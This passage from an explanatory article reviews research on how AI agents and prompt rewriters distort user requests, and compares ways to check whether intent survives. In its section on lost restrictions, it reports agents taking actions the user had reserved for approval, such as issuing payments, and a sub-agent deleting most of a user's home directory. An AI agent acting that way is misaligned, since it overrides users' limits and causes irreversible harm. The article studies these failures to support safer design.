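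The second part of the study is closer to rewriting. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, which let them compare the models' changes to each essay with the student's own.

On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, mostly in the same direction, into an area with no human essays. The models also changed the vocabulary more. On a scale where 0 means the mix of words stayed the same, students mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

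Asking for minimal edits helped only a little.

| Change from the first draft | Students | Models asked for a general revision | Models asked for minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | usually under 5% | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |
| Pronouns | usually under 5% | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |

Losing pronouns mattered because many of the students had argued from personal experience, which the models tended to replace with impersonal claims.

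Even grammar corrections could change an argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the comparison but kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the sentence no longer makes sense. The model also dropped "perhaps". In a request, a similar error could reverse a condition.

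The expert's comments are unlikely to be the main cause of the drift, because the models' revisions generally drifted further without them. Some of the comments in the prompt did ask for changes to content, which gave the models a reason to go beyond grammar.

The essays about money became more neutral, while the essays about self-driving cars tended to become more favorable to the technology, so the model's norm is not always neutral. The third view is right that rewrites drift toward that norm, but the direction depends on the subject, the model and the instruction.

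### What happens when agents rewrite each other's rewrites

A small pull could matter more when one agent rewrites a request for a second, which rewrites it for a third. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the effect of one rewrite with a linear formula:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here x is the opinion in the original text and f(x) is the opinion after rewriting. The neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion that rewriting leaves unchanged. The weight of the original opinion in the rewrite is m, which is between 0 and 1. A low m means a strong pull toward ν.

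The researchers built the formula into a model of a social network in which people influence one another but keep part of their initial opinion. They ran simulations with a curve estimated from Gemma's edits. In some simulations, the average opinion eventually moved 8.9 times as far as one round of editing would have moved it.

A chain of agents can be simpler than a network, because each agent may see only the version before its own. Let x₁ be the result of the first rewrite, x₂ the result of the second, and so on. Subtracting ν from both sides of the formula gives the distance that remains between the text and the neutral point:

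x₁ − ν = m(x − ν)

The second rewrite multiplies that distance by m again:

x₂ − ν = m(x₁ − ν) = m²(x − ν)

After k rewrites the distance is mᵏ(x − ν), and adding ν back gives the position of the text:

xₖ = mᵏx + (1 − mᵏ)ν

Suppose m = 0.9, ν = 0.6 and the original request is at x = 0.2.

| Rewrites | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.55 |

Each step moves the text by at most 0.04, but five steps cover about 41% of the distance to the model's norm. This illustration doesn't show how agents actually behave, because nobody has measured these values of m and ν, and most requests have no natural position on a scale from 0 to 1.

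Under the formula, repeated rewriting also makes different requests more alike. If two requests start at x and z, the gap between them after k rewrites is mᵏ(x − z). With m = 0.9, 59% of the gap remains after five rewrites and 12% after twenty. A long enough chain of rewrites would therefore turn an unusual request and a common one into nearly the same text, even if no single rewrite did.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation for chains of agents. If each handoff loses a share ε of the requester's intent, then k handoffs lose

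1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

At 3% per handoff, five agents lose about 14% of the intent and ten lose about 26%. These figures are also illustrative. Both formulas assume that every step does the same proportional damage, an assumption that experiments can test.

### Telephone games

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts from one to the next, as in the children's game. They tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts became, and found that small biases could build up and pull texts toward particular states, which they call attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. An attractor plays the same role as ν in the formula, so this is some support for the idea of a norm, although the attractor's position varied with the model and the instructions.

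Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran longer chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, using small models to translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a truck driver fined because slabs fell off the truck and wrote off a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, the item described a bus being fined. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

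Stories about traffic fines don't typically end in an explosion, so at least some of this drift was accumulated error rather than movement toward a norm. The formula doesn't account for this error because f always gives the same output for the same input.

The same study tested rephrasing in English, which is closer to what request rewriters do. Three small models, alone or in combination, rephrased 30 news articles 100 times with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Factual accuracy kept falling and had not clearly leveled off by the end.

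In the translation chains, stricter instructions and a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, both reduced the damage. With almost no randomness, accuracy dropped a little in the first two rounds and then held steady. A developer can easily apply both changes to a rewriter.

The problem persists in newer models. Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, sent 200 passages through ten round trips with four translation systems, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. They found three patterns: damage concentrated at the start, continuous drift, and settling into a fixed form. Only the last two resemble the formula, and only loosely.

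The texts stayed fluent while their scores for preserved meaning fell, so a reader who saw only the last version would have little reason to suspect that the meaning had changed. The scoring method may account for part of the fall. When Kopanov and Atanasova read samples, they found that the meaning score penalized some legitimate paraphrases too heavily and serious substitutions in legal texts too lightly.

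In one of their comparisons, GPT-4o mini translated passages into Bulgarian and back. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, overlap with the original was 0.70 after the first round trip and 0.65 after the tenth. The first round trip caused about 86% of the overlap lost over the ten. Real requests rarely pass through ten rewriters, let alone 100, so the first change probably matters more than what happens at the end of a long chain.

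### When a lead agent writes the request

Experiments on delegation are more relevant because they involve actual requests. Anthropic's list of what a lead agent should give each sub-agent does not include the requester's own words, so a lead agent that follows the list has to decide which of those words matter.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested how well this works for simple factual questions, such as the release years of five titles or the economic growth of four countries. In one setup, a single agent could search the web itself. In the other, a lead agent wrote subtasks for sub-agents, which did the searching and saw only what the lead agent wrote. The table gives average accuracy across four models, separately for older facts and for facts too recent to be in the models' training data.

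| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Lead agent that had to delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Lead agent that could choose to delegate | 74% | 64% |

Rewriting caused part of the gap. The prompts listed book titles without saying they were books, and the lead agents often added the type of work themselves. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it got the type right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for recent ones. For example, *The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was right for the song but not for the book the requester meant.

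This is the clearest case here of a request drifting toward what a model already knows. The lead agent didn't know about the new book, so it substituted a familiar song with the same name. The third view includes the same concern about the uncommon terms "thrawn" and "crawled glaze", though in this case the model replaced an uncommon item rather than an uncommon word.

Banning such additions would also exclude useful ones. When a lead agent added the author's name to the title *Sebring*, the name helped the sub-agent find the right book because it was correct. The lead agent was much more likely to be right about familiar books. Marking a guess as such would at least have let the sub-agent consider the alternative.

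The rest of the gap has other causes. For example, when a web page refused access, a single agent could detect the failure and try another source, but a lead agent often received no report of it.

### The restriction that disappears

Losing a restriction can do more harm than getting a date wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks for *MasDrift* in which the user asked for some work but required that certain actions wait for approval. In one, the agents had to check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved. They had access to the tool for issuing payments throughout, and nobody tried to trick them into using it.

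Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. Hierarchies, in which supervisors restated the work for agents below them, did so in 11.7%, although they also completed more of the work. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three.

However, longer chains did not lose more restrictions. Over 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff, whether the hierarchy had one level or three. If each handoff lost a constant 3%, the first of three would account for only about a third of the losses. Deeper hierarchies seem to have done more harm because they gave agents more chances to act after a restriction had been lost. Developers should therefore focus on fixing the first rewrite, since removing later steps would leave most of the losses in place.

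A careful executor can hide a bad rewrite. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, it lost or weakened the user's restriction in 44.7% of tasks but took reserved actions in only 1.0%. When Sol led and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9%. A provider that switches to a cheaper executor may therefore discover a fault that its rewriter already had.

Xu and colleagues also describe an incident from July 2026. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system. It is unclear whether a rewritten instruction contributed, but with narrower access, the agent could not have done that much damage however the instruction was worded.

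### Passing on the original

The obvious remedy is to send the original request along with each rewrite, so that later agents can go back to it. The linear formula shows why this could work. Suppose each agent gives weight λ (lambda) to the original and 1 − λ to the version it received, and then rewrites the mixture:

xₖ₊₁ = f(λx + (1 − λ)xₖ)

If λ is 0, the agent ignores the original and the text drifts all the way to ν. If λ is above 0, the drift stops at

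x* = (mλx + (1 − m)ν) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

With the same numbers as before and λ = 0.5, the text settles at about 0.27, no matter how many agents there are. If every agent works only from the original (λ = 1), it stays at 0.24, the same as after a single rewrite. Passing on the original therefore keeps errors from building up but doesn't correct the first one.

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of preserving a restriction. In the first, a separate agent read the original request and wrote a rule for each tool, and the system checked every action against those rules. This reduced reserved actions for every combination of models and lowered the share of completed tasks by 1.6 percentage points overall. In the second, each agent passed the rules to the next and could tighten but not loosen them. This stopped reserved actions entirely but also blocked up to 54.5% of the steps the user had asked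 for, because agents kept tightening rules without knowing what later work would need.

This is good evidence for keeping the original request to check against. It is weaker evidence for showing it to the executors, which neither this study nor *Lost in Delegation* tested on its own. An executor that sees a line of the original wording might still follow a confident instruction that contradicts it. When GPT-5 described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* as a film, its sub-agent came across the correct book three times in the search results and still guessed 1913.

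So the handoff should also make clear which text takes priority. The sub-agent should follow the lead agent's version on how the work is divided, and the original on what the requester asked for and allowed. If the two conflict, the sub-agent should report it rather than choose between them. In the Lord Huron case, a sub-agent with the original would have seen four other titles, all books from the same year, which is a better clue than anything in the instruction it received.

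A request is usually short, so copying it adds much less text than copying a whole conversation. But some conditions, such as a budget, may come from earlier messages, and the lead agent would have to quote those too. The copy can also reveal more than the recipient needs to know. For example, a tenant's request for a plumber may include the tenant's opinion of the landlord. The lead agent may therefore have to cut parts of a request before it leaves the system, and mark where it did.

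## What comparing the two texts can and cannot show

If a system keeps the original request, software can compare it with the rewrite before any executor acts. The comparison takes little compute and doesn't need the requester. A common measure is embedding similarity, a single number for how close two texts are. *CQC-RAG* (2026), which describes a question-answering system that rewords queries before searching, sampled 500 queries from each of two datasets and found an average similarity above 0.93. It treats values near 1 as a sign of "strict intent preservation". A high score is much weaker evidence of preserved intent than that phrase suggests, because a rewrite can reverse a condition and still score above 0.95.

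### How embedding similarity works

An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers. The 24 models that Opitz and Michail (2026) tested for *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* produce lists of between 384 and 4,096 numbers. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of texts, adjusting it to place the lists for similar texts close together and those for dissimilar texts far apart.

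The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, the measure that Jahani and colleagues used to compare pictures. Suppose the list for a request is just (3, 4) and the list for its rewrite is (4, 3). Drawn as arrows, both have a length of 5. Software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

similarity = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

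This calculation does not identify the conditions in a request. It turns the whole text into one list, which a single word may change very little. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* that models often overlook details such as numbers because training concentrates on the overall meaning of sentences and paragraphs. Two requests for a hotel in Lyon have almost everything in common, even if one is for a refundable room and the other for a non-refundable one.

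A measure based on shared wording will tend to score a reversed instruction higher than a faithful restatement, because reversing an instruction often means changing one word, while restating it can replace nearly all of them. Frias (2026) measured this in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. Reversed instructions scored about 0.72 against the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06.

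### Negation, numbers and swapped roles

Frias audited a working agent system's check, which was supposed to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. In one, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer the drug, and the two texts had a similarity of 0.9608.

The alarm threshold of 0.60 looks far too low, but raising it would not have helped much, because the scores of the broken rewrites (0.832 to 0.9997) overlapped with those of the faithful ones (0.869 to 0.993). The check did especially badly when "must" became "should". In one of the two test sets, every instruction weakened this way scored closer to the original than any faithful rewrite.

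The audit was small, with one author, one deployed system and only 15 faithful rewrites. Frias also found that embeddings can detect some reversals. When a reversal and a paraphrase shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest model configurations ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But real rewrites aren't matched this way, and the audited check did no better than chance when it used one of those stronger models.

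Larger studies have found similar weaknesses. Deng and colleagues tested whether 13 models rated "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" or the same sentence with 5% as closer to the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Across many such questions and number formats, the models were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For three-digit whole numbers, the size of many hotel prices, the average was 50.6%. Opitz and Michail found that two widely used models rated 2.5 meters as more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, apparently because the digits look alike.

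Negation is the standard example of this problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) took a long sentence about funding that "may be available" and found that the negated version had a similarity of 0.98 to the original, while changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave 0.96. Other changes can be harder to detect. For *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested whether models placed an English sentence closer to its translation than an altered version of the sentence. Models made more mistakes when the change swapped who did what to whom, used an opposite, or replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". This last change is a typical way to widen a request.

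In one dataset, accuracy also fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. These tests compared texts across languages, so the figures may not apply to English rewrites of English requests. Length probably has a similar effect there, since one altered condition is a smaller share of a longer text.

### Nearly the same score for very different rewrites

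In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, Inoshita (2026) had a model rewrite 800 news items to make them less sensational. One version only toned down the wording, while the other also added a sentence of background. Inoshita then measured how similar each rewrite was to the original and used a second model to test whether the original entailed the rewrite.

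| | Toned down | Toned down, with background added |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Original entails the rewrite | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Original neither entails nor contradicts it | 3.0% | 68.6% |
| Original contradicts it | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Similarity scores barely changed, while entailment scores dropped sharply. Most of the longer versions added something that was not in the original, though few contradicted it. Such additions may be harmless or even welcome in a news item, but in a request, an added sentence can introduce a new condition.

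Inoshita tested entailment in only one direction, which checks for added content, so a rewrite that left out half of the article could have passed.

Low similarity isn't reliable evidence of lost intent either. For *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) had a model write three alternatives to a simulated customer's message and kept the one least similar to the original. In an airline test, a model judge rated 25.27% of the chosen messages as missing the customer's purpose, compared with 28.12% of the originals.

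Tran (2026) compared similarity directly with a model judge in *perturber*, a paper presenting a tool for making small changes to prompts. The judge assessed whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs meant the same thing. The rank correlation between its verdicts and similarity was 0.57, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. Tran wanted a second measure independent of the judge, and similarity followed the judge too closely to be one. Someone hoping to use similarity instead of a judge would need a higher correlation, since 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in ranks.

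Similarity is still a cheap way to catch a rewrite that has changed the subject altogether.

### Testing entailment in both directions

Software can run the omission and addition checks with an entailment model, which classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment has a direction, unlike similarity, so the result shows whether a rewrite has widened or narrowed the request.

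Evidence on how well this works is mixed. *D-Judge* (2026) found that two-way entailment matched human judgments of 100 rewritten answers better than a similarity threshold did. Frias replaced similarity with an entailment model, which scored 0.831 on one set of rewrites (0.5 is chance) but only 0.533 on a set from a separate writing session. The second set was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. A developer should at least test an entailment model on requests that someone else wrote.

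Entailment models mostly learn from statements, so it may help to rewrite each condition as a statement, such as "The hotel is refundable". But even a perfect entailment model can show only that the rewrite added something, not whether the requester minds.

### Questions and reconstruction

Another method is to write questions about the original and answer them from each text. If the answers differ, something has changed. *AskQE* (2025) uses questions and answers to find serious errors in translations for people who can't read the target language. On biomedical texts, it led to better decisions about whether to accept a translation than other automatic quality measures did.

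This method finds only the changes that someone thinks to ask about. If every question comes from the Seattle request, the added sunset changes none of the answers. Writing questions about the rewrite as well fixes this. For example, "What time of day is it?" can be answered from the 86-word version but not from the original.

In reconstruction, a model sees only the rewrite and tries to recover the request, much as translators check a text by translating it back. *M-GATE* (2026), in describing its own translation test, repeats the classic objection that a bad translation can come back right and a good one can come back garbled. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in farm machinery manuals, cites earlier research in which back-translation scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier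 Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that the method works well with the strongest current models, but its evidence also concerns how whole models rank. Reconstruction is therefore better for choosing a rewriter than for checking a single rewrite.

When the text is a request, the model reconstructing it can also guess what people usually ask for. Given the long Seattle prompt and asked for the short request behind it, a model might well answer "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", which would match the original perfectly even though the rewrite added a sunset and a mountain. But if a rewriter had changed "thrawn" to "stubborn", the model would almost certainly not recover the Scots word. Reconstruction is therefore more useful for finding unusual details that a rewrite removed, which concern the third view, than for finding additions.

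*When Less is More* (2026) shows that a reconstructed text can closely match the original's wording and still get details wrong. In its experiments, models compressed texts into a short numerical memory, from which another model rebuilt them. At the mildest compression, the rebuilt texts matched the original wording more closely when a large Llama model made the memory than when a much smaller one did (0.97 against 0.90). But accuracy on questions about details such as who did what was 64% with the large model and 82% with the small one. In one error, a white strawberry became red. Compressing a text into numbers differs from rewording a prompt, but both can replace an unusual fact with a likely one.

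### A model as judge

A model judge can apply a written rule. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewording math, logic and coding problems, used a strict rule that a rewrite could not drop, weaken, add or replace any constraint. Software looked for obvious faults such as missing numbers, a model compared each rewrite with the original, and people checked samples. On 240 of the rewrites, two people agreed 95.0% of the time about whether the rule had been followed, or 0.72 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

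More specific questions should give more useful verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a model first decides whether two scientific sentences state the same facts, then whether the second is broader, narrower or the same in scope. People supplied the reference answers about scope, because with answers from a model the study would have measured only whether two models agreed.

Rewording can also change a judge's verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave judges several versions of their instructions that human annotators considered equivalent, but the verdicts were often inconsistent. Developers can test for this with two kinds of altered text, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does. The judge should change its verdict when the altered text keeps the topic but reverses the correct verdict, and should keep its verdict when the text is only paraphrased.

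A judge also needs to see every condition on the request, including any from earlier messages. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that feedback from a judge without the relevant material can be worse than no feedback. In one test, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, and its feedback did nearly as much damage.

Even when a comparison correctly finds that two texts mean the same thing, they may produce different results. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, eight models solved between 43.7% and 63.6% of the problems as originally worded. When a problem counted as solved if the original or any permitted rewording led to the right answer, the models solved between 80.0% and 86.4%. That is an upper limit, since nobody can choose the best wording without knowing the answers, but it shows how much wording affects an executor. Tran gives examples in which doubling a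 space turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Marking errors by type and severity

Professional translators often assess quality by marking errors. In the German scholar Juliane House's model, an assessor describes the original's subject, medium and relationship to the reader, works out the text's function, and then looks for mismatches in the translation. An assessor using this model would notice that the tenant's "fed up" had become polite dissatisfaction. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a more detailed scheme in which assessors mark each error, name its type (such as omission, addition or mistranslation) and rate its severity.

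*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies a similar method to reworded safety rules. Annotators mark six features of each rewrite as preserved, weakened or broken. The features include the strength of words such as "must" and "should", the behavior the rule covers, and its exceptions.

This takes longer than computing a score, and the assessor has to judge severity without knowing what the requester cares about most. But the requester can read the result and dispute any mark in it.

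### A hotel in Lyon

Suppose someone asks an agent for "a refundable hotel in Lyon, three nights, under €150 a night, not near the station". The rewriter turns this into "an affordable hotel in central Lyon, three nights, close to transport". The rewrite reads well and stays on topic.

| In the request | In the rewrite | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| in Lyon | in central Lyon | kept |
| three nights | three nights | kept |
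| under €150 a night | affordable | weakened |
| refundable | nothing | dropped |
| not near the station | close to transport | put at risk |
| nothing | central | added |
| nothing | close to transport | added |

Replacing the station condition with "close to transport" is worse than dropping it. Without the condition, the agent might pick a hotel anywhere, but "close to transport" gives it a reason to look near the station. The agent could still pick a suitable hotel by chance, because some hotel may satisfy both the original request and the rewrite.

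An automatic check could catch part of this. *POaaS* (2026) describes a prompt rewriter that counts how many numbers, quotations, addresses and capitalized two-word names survive. The Lyon request contains only one such item, "150". Losing it adds 0.2 to the rewrite's drift score. By default, the system rejects any rewrite of a clean prompt that scores above 0.18, so it would reject this one. If the rewriter restored "under €150", the penalty would disappear, even though "refundable" would still be missing and the hotel could still be next to the station.

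### Why an average hides a broken condition

Let kᵢ be 1 if the rewrite keeps condition i and 0 if it does not. The average over n conditions is

(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / n

Suppose a better rewrite keeps everything in the Lyon request except "refundable". It scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the request had contained 20 conditions and the rewrite had lost only that one, it would score 0.95. In either case, the requester could lose nearly €450 if they cancel the trip. So as people write more careful requests with more conditions, losing one condition lowers the average score less, even if that condition matters just as much.

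POaaS adds its penalty only when fewer than 80% of the items remain, so losing one item in five brings no penalty. Error marking has the same weakness if assessors add up the marks. In the study by Lai and Li, each error lowered a translation's score by at most half a point out of ten, so a text with one reversed condition and no other faults would still have scored at least 9.5.

The remedy is to keep hard conditions out of the average. A rewrite passes only if

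kᵢ = 1 for every hard condition i

and the average covers the rest. *Intent Engine* (2026), a system that turns plain-language requests into settings for computing services, reports both an overlap score and an exact match, which requires the whole set of conditions to be right. Exact matching makes every condition hard. This suits machine settings, but it would also reject a hotel search over a mild preference for a balcony.

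Comparing the request with the rewrite can't show which conditions are requirements and which are only preferences, so someone still has to decide. Words like "under" and "not" are clues, but "not near the station" could come from a light sleeper who needs a quiet room or from someone who vaguely prefers the old town.

Listing the conditions can also introduce errors. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) had 11 models extract the structure of 19 instruction files for agents, with up to three usable runs each. Repeated runs of the same model on the same file overlapped by only 0.22 on average, though some of the disagreement may come from different names for the same item. The conditions in a hotel request are much easier to list, but it is still safer to make the list once, from the original, and use it for every later comparison.

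### Filling a slot with what the user meant

In the Lyon rewrite, "affordable" addresses price but does not preserve what the requester said about it. In *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Gang Peng (2026) proposes scoring these two things separately. Peng divides a request into eight slots: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Each slot has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The score rᵢ records whether the result fills the slot at all, and fᵢ records whether it fills the slot with what the user specified.

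filled = Σ wᵢrᵢ

filled as meant = Σ wᵢfᵢ

Peng wrote 30 detailed requests and removed one slot at a time. Six models produced 2,880 results in Chinese, English and Japanese. A model judge gave each result an overall mark out of five, then scored how well its slots matched the complete request. Among the results with usable scores, 25.7% in Chinese and 58.6% in English got full marks overall but scored below 0.8 on whether the slots were filled as meant.

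In seven of every eight cases, Peng had deleted a detail that the model then had to guess, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary requests. They show how often the overall mark failed to reflect a poor guess. Two people rated 25 of those results and gave them an average of 3.12, where the model judge had given 5. But they also gave results from complete requests only 3.90, where the model judge had given 4.90, so about half of the gap probably reflects stricter marking overall. The two people hardly agreed on overall marks, and they rated only 60 results in all.

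The combined score is also an average, so a result can get a slot with a weight of 0.2 or less completely wrong and still score 0.8. "Refundable" doesn't clearly belong to any of the eight slots.

Peng's *Intent Signal Theory* (2026) builds a general account around this distinction. It traces a request from the user's goal to a structured description of that goal, then to the prompt and the output. Its main result, the "Theorem of Irreversible Intent Loss", is that if a detail is missing from the prompt, and a model can't infer it from the rest of the prompt or from its training, nothing the model does with the prompt can recover it. The theorem follows from a standard result in information theory, that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

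The argument is sound, but it assumes that the model can't infer the detail, which is already most of the conclusion. It is still a useful reminder for people who build rewriters. A rewriter that sees only "a hotel in Lyon" can add a plausible budget, but it will match the requester's only by luck. The rewriter could get the real budget from earlier messages, from stored preferences or by asking the requester, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

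Peng, the sole author of this work, co-founded Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, which develops software for writing structured prompts. Peng declares this interest and has published the data, but other researchers have not yet replicated the findings. The case for scoring the two things separately doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

An earlier experiment, Peng's *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), is closer to request rewriting. An AI expanded one-sentence prompts into specifications of about 1,000 words. In English, the results averaged 4.23 out of 5 for matching the user's goal, the same average as results from specifications Peng prepared by hand. But the judge compared each result with the specification it came from, so the AI's version counted as the user's goal. If the AI had added a €200 budget to the Lyon traveler's request, a room at €190 would have counted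 as a success. No user reviewed the expanded prompts before the models answered them.

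## Measuring against the requester instead of the text

The person decorating a holiday flat and the person illustrating a wet November morning typed the same six words about Seattle, so comparing the request with the rewrite gives the same result for both. To learn about the intended set (I), a developer needs other evidence, from the requester or from what the executor does with each version.

### Running both versions

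Most executors work partly at random, so even two pictures from the same prompt will differ. Comparing one picture from the request with one from the rewrite therefore shows very little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, proposed a better comparison. They collect several answers to the original prompt and several to an altered one, then measure how similar the original's answers are to each other and to the altered prompt's answers. If the alteration made no difference, the two sets of scores should look alike.

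Suppose a developer makes ten pictures from the Seattle request and ten from each of three rewrites. Two pictures match if they have the same lighting.

| Prompt | Day | Sunset | Night | Fog | Matches with the original's pictures | Matches among its own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | – | 31% |
| Same request, reordered | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 36% | 29% |
| "in fog" added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
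| "at sunset" added | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 100% |

The ten pictures made from the original request form 45 pairs, of which 14 (31%) match, so the pictures vary even when the request stays the same. Pictures from the reordered version match the original's at a similar rate, 36%, but pictures from the fog version never do.

To see whether chance could explain the gap of 31 percentage points, the developer pools the original's pictures with the fog pictures, reshuffles them into two groups of ten, and recalculates the gap. Only about 1% of the possible reshuffles produce a gap that large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test requires no new pictures.

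The sunset version shows how this comparison can mislead. It eliminated every day and night picture, but its pictures match the original's 30% of the time, almost as often as the original's match each other (31%). This is because the original had already produced three sunsets, and each of them matches all ten new pictures. Rauba and colleagues use a finer similarity score and compare the whole spread of scores, so a near tie like this is less likely, but they don't measure how similar the altered prompt's answers are to each other. The last column of the table gives that figure, which makes the narrowing obvious. Since rewriters often narrow requests, a developer should calculate all three figures.

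Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two prompts are equivalent. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough test can't detect anything. The remedy is to choose a margin m in advance and test whether the difference, Δ, is smaller:

|Δ| < m

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, set its margin at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale. Such tests need a lot of data. Suppose each prompt produces a sunset in 30% of its pictures on average. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the two rates differ by less than 10 percentage points, the developer needs about 360 pictures from each prompt. That is feasible when testing a rewriter before release, but not for every request.

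A rewrite can change the outcomes for the better. Suppose a requester asks for beach pictures "with no umbrellas" and 9 of 20 have none. If the rewriter deletes that phrase and 18 of 20 then have none, the rewrite has helped. Copying "clean up" unchanged leaves the outcomes the same, even if the agent deletes files the requester wanted sorted. Comparing outcomes therefore tests whether a rewrite preserved intent only if someone has said which outcomes are acceptable. It also requires a safe place to run both versions, such as a copy of the folder.

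### Separating intent from wording

A related method tests many requests at once. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, start from the idea that a model's answers should change when the user wants something different and stay the same when only the wording changes. They divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares:

- intent sensitivity (IS), the share due to differences in what the user wants
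- articulation sensitivity (AS), the share due to different wordings of the same intent
- model uncertainty (MU), the share that remains when the same prompt is repeated

If v is a numerical answer, I an intent and p a prompt that expresses it, then:

IS = Var(E[v | I]) / Var(v)

AS = E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] / Var(v)

MU = E[Var(v | p)] / Var(v)

IS + AS + MU = 1

Here E means an average and Var a variance. (In these formulas, I stands for one intent, not for the set of acceptable outcomes.)

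Suppose people ask how many minutes it takes to drive to an airport 10 km or 30 km away, using two wordings for each distance. The average answers are 18 and 22 minutes for the shorter trip and 38 and 42 for the longer one. The averages for the two trips, 20 and 40, have a variance of 100. For each trip, the average answers to the two wordings have a variance of 4. If repeated answers to one prompt have a variance of 96, the total is 200, so IS is 50%, AS is 2% and MU is 48%.

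Kunievsky and Evans also combine the shares into two summary scores. The meaningful variability share (MVS) leaves out the random part, and the intent comprehension index (ICI) balances MVS against IS:

MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS)

For their experiment, they had GPT-4.1 write 24 estimation questions on subjects such as transport, health and personal finance. Changing the values in each question, such as a person's income, gave 12 intents. They made ten paraphrases by translating each question through a chain of languages and back into English, then asked five Llama and Gemma models for 25 answers to each version. This produced almost 1.8 million answers.

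Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models and about 50% in answers from the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so models that respond more to intent may also respond more to phrasing. The small models had higher MVS scores, but only because their answers were mostly random and depended little on the prompt. Wording mattered more for questions about social planning than for those about transport, health or personal finance.

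These results come from older models and questions with numerical answers, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. Translation can also change a question's meaning. GPT-4.1 filtered the paraphrases and people checked samples, but any change in meaning they missed would be counted as a change in wording only. The method measures consistency, not correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong estimate for every wording of a question can still score well.

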